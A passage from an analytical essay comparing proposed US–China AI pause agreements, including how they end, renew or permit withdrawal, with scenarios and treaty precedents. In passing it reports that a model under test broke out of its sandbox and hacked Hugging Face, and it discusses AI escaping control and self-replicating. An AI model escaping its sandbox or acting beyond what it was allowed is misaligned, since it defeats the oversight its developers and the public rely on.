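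The follower in the main example is weak. Its own research matches what the leader could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute, and diffusion supplies 81% of its progress. Gan inferred both figures from the assumed lead and catch-up time, and nobody has measured them. If diffusion supplied 61% instead, the date would move from month 18.9 to month 8. If China has substantial compute of its own, a pause between it and the United States might therefore have less time than the main example suggests.

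The model also assumes that the follower hides its whole research programme, which makes the date too early. If inspectors watched most of its chips and it could use only a tenth of its compute in secret, its research capacity would fall by a factor of about three. With Gan's other values unchanged, it would then need nearly 11 months to catch up after two years of pause, instead of 5.74, and the window would stay above 6.89 months for the full 36 months. But a smaller programme is harder to find, so each unit of monitoring would cost more.

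The cost of monitoring is itself a guess. At the start of the main example, monitoring consumes more than half of what each country gains from the pause. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, gives a much lower estimate, with compliance checks adding perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. If he is right, governments could afford far more monitoring than in the game. But Kokotajlo is defending his own plan, and hardware is not the only burden. Inspections can also expose military secrets, a risk that the game leaves out.

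The model also leaves out repeated dealings between the two governments, which could make cooperation easier, and false alarms, which could make it harder. Even where an agreement can hold, both countries may race, because racing remains the best response to a rival that races.

### Stopping the growth of compute

The catch-up time falls during the pause only because compute keeps growing. If compute stopped growing on the day of signing, the catch-up time would stay at about 15 months throughout the pause, given Gan's other values. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that governments could halt the production of new AI chips if they could not track it, because so few companies can make them. One Dutch company, ASML, builds all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of those chips. Halting production would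 be expensive, and companies that expected the pause to end in two years would lobby hard against the halt.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of enforcement, because better algorithms will let cheaters use smaller sites. Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them. Halting production would keep new chips out of hidden sites, but it would not help find the chips already there or stop researchers from making better use of them.

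The parties could instead lower the ceiling on capability as their response time shrinks. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes this, citing the Iran deal as precedent. A pause would permit a model only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would need an estimated two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. The post aims for a true breakout time of at least one year, but requires a longer estimate because the estimate might be badly wrong. If a better algorithm leaked, the parties would destroy their most capable models or cut the number of chips anyone could hold.

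Under an extension of Gan's formula for equal countries, an agreement that starts two to three years from danger would remain viable for roughly 31 to 46 months, compared with 12.4 months for one that starts a year away. To gain the extra time, governments would have to give up models that their companies already sell and agree on how far each model is from danger, which nobody yet knows how to measure.

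## Replacing the fixed date with renewals or conditions

A date chosen at signing cannot reflect what the parties later learn about algorithms, hidden chips or safety research. Three recent proposals for a mutual halt therefore end the limits in other ways. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date, and its limits stay until the leading members agree to loosen them. Finke keeps a date but makes it a deadline for agreeing on conditions for relaxing the limits. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China slow AI down together, the two countries can extend the timetable.

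### How each proposal ends

Under the MIRI draft, an Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Changes to the main articles require the council's consensus. A technical body can adjust details such as the compute thresholds unless the council vetoes the change. The council invites all members to a review conference every three years.

Scher and colleagues describe the conditions for lifting the limits only in general terms. They suggest a field of alignment research with a years-long record of solving problems, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored development project. Governments could add other conditions, such as measures against mass unemployment or the concentration of power.

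A member may withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, which is the usual wording in arms treaties. During those 12 months, it must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It would place its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under council-approved control, or make them permanently unusable. Even then, other members could take "Protective Actions" if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. These range from cyber operations to military strikes on AI hardware.

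Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires 90 days' notice. An earlier version of the clause, *Article XV* of a model treaty, contained the same duties but put a central international agency in charge of them, whereas the newer draft relies more on the American and Chinese governments.

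Finke's agreement would run for five years. During that time, the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits and later judge whether they had been met. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke doesn't specify what would happen if they still hadn't agreed after the extension, but presumably the limits would lapse. A party could leave because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, and it would keep all its hardware.

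In Plan A, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. They raise a shared ceiling on AI capability in the early 2030s, pause in 2035 at about the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's announcement.

These dates are not binding. The pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a Planned Obsolescence blog post on the scenario, similarly describes a deal that lets both countries take the time they need to gain confidence in their systems.

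The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text but speaks only for himself, explains the timing in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Governments would give their expert-level AIs the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons once they were very certain that the AIs were fully aligned, perhaps around 2040. Building superintelligence would require a higher standard of proof. In the scenario, superintelligence follows soon afterwards "just for narrative flow", but Alexander would wait until 2100 if the aligned AIs advised it.

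Before that handover, however, he thinks the two countries have little time. He wants them to achieve their aims within a decade or two, because arms-control agreements tend to break down. The AI Futures Project also estimates that China could hide about 1.5% of its chips, and that a secret programme using them would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If alignment took 30 years, Plan A's rules would allow the pause to continue, but its supporters would not expect the agreement to last that long. In Gan's model, the two countries lose their reason to keep such a pause much sooner.

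Plan A would also let each side destroy the computing capacity that the other had added since the signing if the deal collapsed. The new data centres could have kill switches or stand in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia, say, and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed. This addresses the problem that a race resumes faster after a pause because companies own more chips. Scher and colleagues mention similar measures as optional ways to make withdrawal harder, but leave them out of their draft.

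### Finke's four criteria

Finke judges possible ways to end or loosen the limits by four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the condition is met when the risk has actually fallen, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it.
- **Verifiability:** everybody can tell whether the parties have met the condition, and trusts the evidence.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** a government can still find a way out if its view of the risks and benefits changes.
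- **Precedent:** similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

| Way of ending the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in preparedness, including expert consensus | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a joint global project | Medium | High | Low | Low |

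An agreement with no relaxation condition gets a medium rating for accuracy. It would end too early only if every party misjudged the danger, but it might continue after the danger had passed.

Finke puts accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect it to bring large economic benefits. Progress in preparedness then ranks best, because it is the only option in the table that rates high on accuracy. A less worried government might care more about verifiability and precedent, and would then choose the fixed date. Parties that disagree about how dangerous AI is could therefore also disagree about how the limits should end.

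The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and some are debatable. The medium accuracy rating for an incident-free record seems too high, because Finke himself doubts that a lack of incidents under the limits would show that development without the limits was safe.

### Tests that are easy to check and tests that track the danger

Nothing in the table rates high on both accuracy and verifiability. For example, experts might argue for years about whether they had reached a consensus that alignment works. Negotiators will therefore be tempted to use tests that have a clear procedure but measure a proxy for safety.

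Finke describes research showing how such a test can mislead. Well-rewarded testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had made the first result its condition for relaxing limits, the parties would have relaxed them because of a defence that soon failed. More testing would make the condition more accurate for misuse by people, but it would reveal little about whether a more capable AI would pursue goals of its own.

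Requiring a record free of incidents has similar weaknesses. One database lists 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. The parties could hardly demand zero, so they would have to agree on which incidents were serious and whether the AI, its user or its manufacturer had caused them. Governments could also argue over whether to count failures during tests, such as when a model that OpenAI was testing broke out of its sandbox and hacked the company Hugging Face. Anyone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an incident. Above all, the record would cover the weaker systems that the agreement allows, not the stronger ones that developers would build after it ended.

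A joint project's existence would be easy to verify, and the project would reduce the pressure to race. But its members would still have to decide when it was safe to proceed. If lifting the limits required a particular state to join the project, that state could keep the limits in force by refusing.

An expert council comes closest to measuring the danger directly. Finke suggests asking it how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years with the limits in place and without them. A government might still reject the answer because it is more or less cautious than the council, or worries more about unemployment than rogue AI. The council could instead judge narrower questions. It might list research problems, as mathematicians did with the Millennium Prize Problems, and require solutions before the limits loosen.

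One such problem would be to prove mathematically that an AI system cannot produce certain harmful outputs. This condition would be unusually easy to verify, because experts could check a proof with little room for argument. But many AI developers think provable safety is out of reach, and a system that satisfied the theorem could still be dangerous in some way the theorem did not cover. Finke treats none of these conditions as sufficient by itself.

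The parties could avoid the problem by limiting dangerous capabilities directly, such as an AI's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Such a limit would need no condition for relaxing it because it would never restrict safe systems. But it would require a measure of capability that developers could not manipulate, and Finke concedes that no such measure exists. A compute cap is easier to enforce, but it needs a separate test for when it has served its purpose.

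Finke proposes waiting to choose the conditions for relaxing the restrictions. The proposal is modeled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they knew which restrictions they would need, and agreed on binding ones two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion, Finke would impose the restrictions at once and leave only those conditions for later. When the parties set them, they would have several years of evidence about how the restrictions affect safety research.

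The ozone precedent is an encouraging sign that governments are willing to finish an agreement later, but Finke's organisation would have a harder task. The ozone negotiators had to decide how far to restrict particular chemicals, while the organisation would have to define when AI is safe enough. Researchers have not managed to do that, and five years may not be enough.

### Who has to agree

Whatever test the parties choose, they need a default rule for when they disagree about it. The limits can either lapse unless the parties renew them or continue unless the parties end them.

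Suppose two powers decide independently whether they want a halt to continue, and each has a 70% chance of wanting it to. There is a 49% chance that both do, a 9% chance that neither does and a 42% chance that they disagree. If the halt lapses unless both agree to renew it, it has a 49% chance of continuing. If it continues unless both agree to end it, the chance is 91%. The difference comes from the 42% of cases in which they disagree, where the default decides the outcome.

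A withdrawal clause weakens this effect. If a government that failed to persuade the other to end the halt withdrew half the time, the limits would survive 70% of the time. The default would also matter less if the two powers usually agreed, since it decides the outcome only when they disagree.

| Agreement | What keeps the limits in force | What loosens or ends them |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | No decision needed | Consensus of the Executive Council |
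| Finke, after five years | All parties accept the conditions or a two-year extension | Any party refuses both |
| Finke, once the parties have accepted conditions | No decision needed | The organisation finds that the parties have met the conditions |
| Plan A | Both powers go on observing the shared ceiling | Both agree to raise it, or one abandons the deal |

Earlier agreements used both defaults. Under snapback, sanctions on Iran would return unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief. In 1995, the NPT's members could choose how long to extend the treaty, but not whether to end it.

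Agreement on conditions also becomes less likely as the number of parties grows. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries sign, which makes 33 governments. If each had a 98% chance of accepting the proposed conditions and they decided independently, the chance that all would accept is only 51%. Allies often decide together, so the real odds might be better. Finke also suggests that the agreement could name a smaller group whose consent is enough.

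Scher and colleagues give the council only two members at first. Other countries may recommend amendments, but the council does not have to adopt them. This makes decisions easier to reach, but most countries in the agreement would have to accept limits that have no end date and that they cannot vote to end.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to leave a treaty, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. Finke thinks an AI agreement might meet this test if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members.

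A state that is the only one to renounce frontier AI should not rely on this rule. If AGI arrives elsewhere in year 6 of its ten-year promise, the other parties can reply that everyone discussed this possibility before signing, so it was foreseen. The state would do better to have the agreement specify that its promise ends if another country builds AGI. The parties would still have to define AGI and find out whether somebody had built it, perhaps in secret.

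### New START

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on strategic nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term that could be renewed only once. In early 2021, the two governments extended it by five years. Either country could also withdraw at three months' notice. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, accusing the United States of violations, though Alexander attributes the suspension to tensions over Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026, and its limits no longer bind either country.

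By then, the two governments had nothing left to renew. To keep the limits legally binding, they would have had to negotiate a new agreement after three years in which Russia had not taken part. Finke's proposal allows only one two-year extension, so it could leave the parties in the same position. If they failed to agree on conditions by year 7, they would need a new agreement when their relations were probably at their worst.

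Russia also stopped participating while the treaty formally remained in force, without giving notice or waiting for the end date. The treaty's clauses on duration and withdrawal did not describe this option. In an AI halt, three years without inspections could be long enough for a state to build large data centres and train forbidden models. An AI agreement could treat a suspension of inspections as notice of withdrawal, so that the other parties could respond at once.

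An unlimited term would not necessarily have saved New START. The 1972 treaty on missile defences and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles both had unlimited duration. The United States withdrew from the first in 2002 and, citing Russian violations, from the second in 2019. Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the 1987 treaty's limits. Both treaties still lasted about 30 years, twice as long as New START. This is weak evidence for unlimited terms, because three treaties are a small sample and governments may choose unlimited terms when they already expect an agreement to last.

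Fixed-term limits can also last for decades if each treaty leads to another. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 was followed by a second treaty and then by New START, and Alexander counts this as a few decades of success. The risk is that governments may be unwilling to agree to a replacement when one is needed.

### Conditions that nobody ever meets

A halt that ends only when AI is safe might never end. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but he thinks a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could plausibly do it in a few years. Plan A therefore lets developers build expert-level AI before the pause, whereas the MIRI draft would stop before AI could automate AI research. If Kokotajlo is right, the MIRI draft would forbid the AI that could meet its conditions fastest.

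Scher and colleagues reply that early AGIs may be unable to solve the problem quickly, or may be misaligned and unwilling to help, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to create. They concede that a very cautious plan to automate alignment research might work, but would not stake humanity's survival on it. On this view, a test can stay unmet for decades and still be working, because the danger it measures remains.

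That answer depends on the agreement lasting through the wait. A reader's *Executive summary* of Plan A gives two reasons why Plan A rejects a complete and permanent pause: the pause would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades, perhaps restarting the race in worse political conditions, and it could not stop every covert project. Alexander adds that the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic accumulates while people wait for AI that might help prevent either.

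These criticisms apply only partly to the MIRI draft, which is meant to end once AI is safe and includes measures against covert projects. Scher and colleagues themselves expect that leaders might have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project and abandoning the agreement so they can build superintelligence first. One of Plan A's authors, replying to a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, called a long shutdown a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. The disagreement is mainly about whether governments can sustain a halt for decades and how much safety research is possible without stronger AI.

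### A veto over resuming

If the council must agree before the limits loosen, either the United States or China can keep them in place. A trailing power might do so even after its own experts think development is safe, because the halt prevents the leader from moving further ahead. It could demand concessions on trade or territory in return for its consent. The leader could do the same if it had the most to lose from competition.

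Letting one power loosen the limits alone is not obviously better, because the more reckless government would then decide for both. Scher and colleagues value the requirement for consensus because it protects the thresholds from short-term pressure. The veto is also limited in practice, since a government that finds it intolerable can threaten to withdraw. Finke's organisation offers a partial solution, because the parties agree on the test before they know exactly whom it will favour. If the organisation then finds that the parties have met the test, a government that objects has to challenge the finding instead of withholding its consent.

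Plan A leaves this problem almost entirely to bargaining, which is the central complaint of an online critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that can learn new skills after its release. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a mutual ban. The critique argues that an international agreement should supply a procedure for such disputes, and that without one, governments would hesitate to let a rival destroy their data centres.

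The powers' ability to destroy each other's computing capacity also complicates ending the agreement. A power whose economy depended less on AI could destroy both sides' new data centres to gain an advantage. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but governments would have to rely on experts who disagree with each other to learn that a dangerous AI project had begun. The critic therefore expects decision-makers to fear that somebody will use the kill switches for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

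A member of the Plan A team replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure. Research transparency and mutual vulnerability, in this member's view, would improve on the present situation even if governments had to settle each dispute as it arose. The reply is fair as a comparison with an unrestricted race, but it does not remove the difficulty for a pause that is supposed to last until both sides agree that AI is safe, because the largest dispute would be over whether to resume.

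### Signing without a known way out

Governments may refuse to sign an agreement if they cannot tell how it ends. Finke expects their assessments of AI to change faster than in most areas of policy, so they will want a plausible exit. Some who prefer Plan A criticize the MIRI draft for lacking one. The draft's defenders answer that a council with the power to change the rules is an exit plan, and that the people who eventually see convincing evidence of safety will be better able to write the details.

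The defence is reasonable for the United States and China, which control the council. A smaller country has to trust that those two will one day agree to lift limits that also preserve their own lead. Finke's plan offers more to a smaller country, which would have a say on the conditions and know when the first stage ends. But if every party knows it can end the halt by rejecting each proposed condition for five years, a government that wants to resume development can easily do so without opposing safety in principle.

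Several treaties of unlimited duration have attracted almost every country, including the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. But those treaties ban weapons that most governments did not want, whereas an AI halt would also forgo large economic benefits. Scher and colleagues would offset some of this loss by letting members run existing AI models and by denying AI hardware to countries outside the agreement. A government deciding whether to join would then compare membership with losing access to AI hardware, rather than with freedom to develop AI as it likes.

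### Leaving an unlimited agreement

An unlimited term does little good if a major power can leave once AGI is within reach. The MIRI draft tries to solve this by requiring any state that withdraws to give up its AI hardware. That could deter a country that depends on others for chips and cannot resist the council's pressure, but it is much less likely to deter the United States or China. If either withdrew to build AGI, it would hardly give up the data centres it needed, and the other would have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power's infrastructure.

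Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the NPT and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions, as evidence that barriers to withdrawal can fail. They hope that leaders who understand the danger will not want to leave. If so, the duties mainly reassure the remaining members. Otherwise, they may achieve little against the countries that matter most.

Scher and colleagues chose a 12-month notice period so that a departing state would have time to dismantle its capacity under supervision. Finke's four-month period is meant to let members keep ahead of an outside competitor, and it falls at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a set of 86 international agreements. If one of the leading states left, four months would give the remaining members little time to respond, and the departing state would still have all its chips. Requiring longer notice from the leading states than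 from other members might help, but the agreement would then bind them for longer while they faced an outside competitor.

### AGI becomes feasible in year 6

Suppose that in year 6 of a mutual halt, American and Chinese engineers conclude that they could build AGI within a few months using chips they already own. Safety researchers do not yet know how to control it.

If the agreement has New START's terms, the limits bind both countries until the end of year 10, then lapse unless both agree to a single extension of up to five years. Safety researchers have at least four more years if neither country withdraws or suspends its participation. But both countries know when the limits end and what they could build the next day, so they have strong reason to prepare.

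Under the MIRI draft, the limits stay in force in year 6 without any decision. The second review conference falls in the same year, and the technical body could lower the compute thresholds in response to the engineers' findings. AGI is then delayed until both powers agree that the conditions for relaxing the limits are met. If the United States gives notice instead, it remains legally bound until year 7 and should spend those 12 months giving up its chips. If it keeps them and starts training, it could finish well before the notice period ends. China would have to detect the training and stop it within months.

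Finke's proposal has three possible outcomes, depending on what happened in year 5:

- The parties accepted relaxation conditions. The limits are still in force, and AGI has to wait until the organisation finds the conditions met.
- They rejected the conditions but extended the agreement. They have until the end of year 7 to agree, now knowing that AGI is within reach.
- They agreed on neither. The limits lapsed a year before AGI became feasible, and the race to build it has already resumed.

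In the first two cases, a party could argue that the breakthrough is an extraordinary event and give notice of withdrawal. Four months later it would be free to use all its chips, possibly before the end of year 6. The other parties might dispute its reasons, as many states still dispute North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT, but their objections would not stop the training run.

Under Plan A, the two countries build AI at the level of top human experts by 2035, the plan's year 6, so AGI in that sense breaks no rule. They keep it in guarded data centres, use it for alignment research and pause before building superintelligence. If AGI becomes feasible earlier than they expected, they can hold the shared ceiling below it for longer, as long as both want to. If the deal collapses in 2035, they can destroy the data centres built since 2029, which would slow the race that followed. Their researchers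 would still have what they had learned about building AGI, and copies of the finished models would fit on a small number of the remaining chips.
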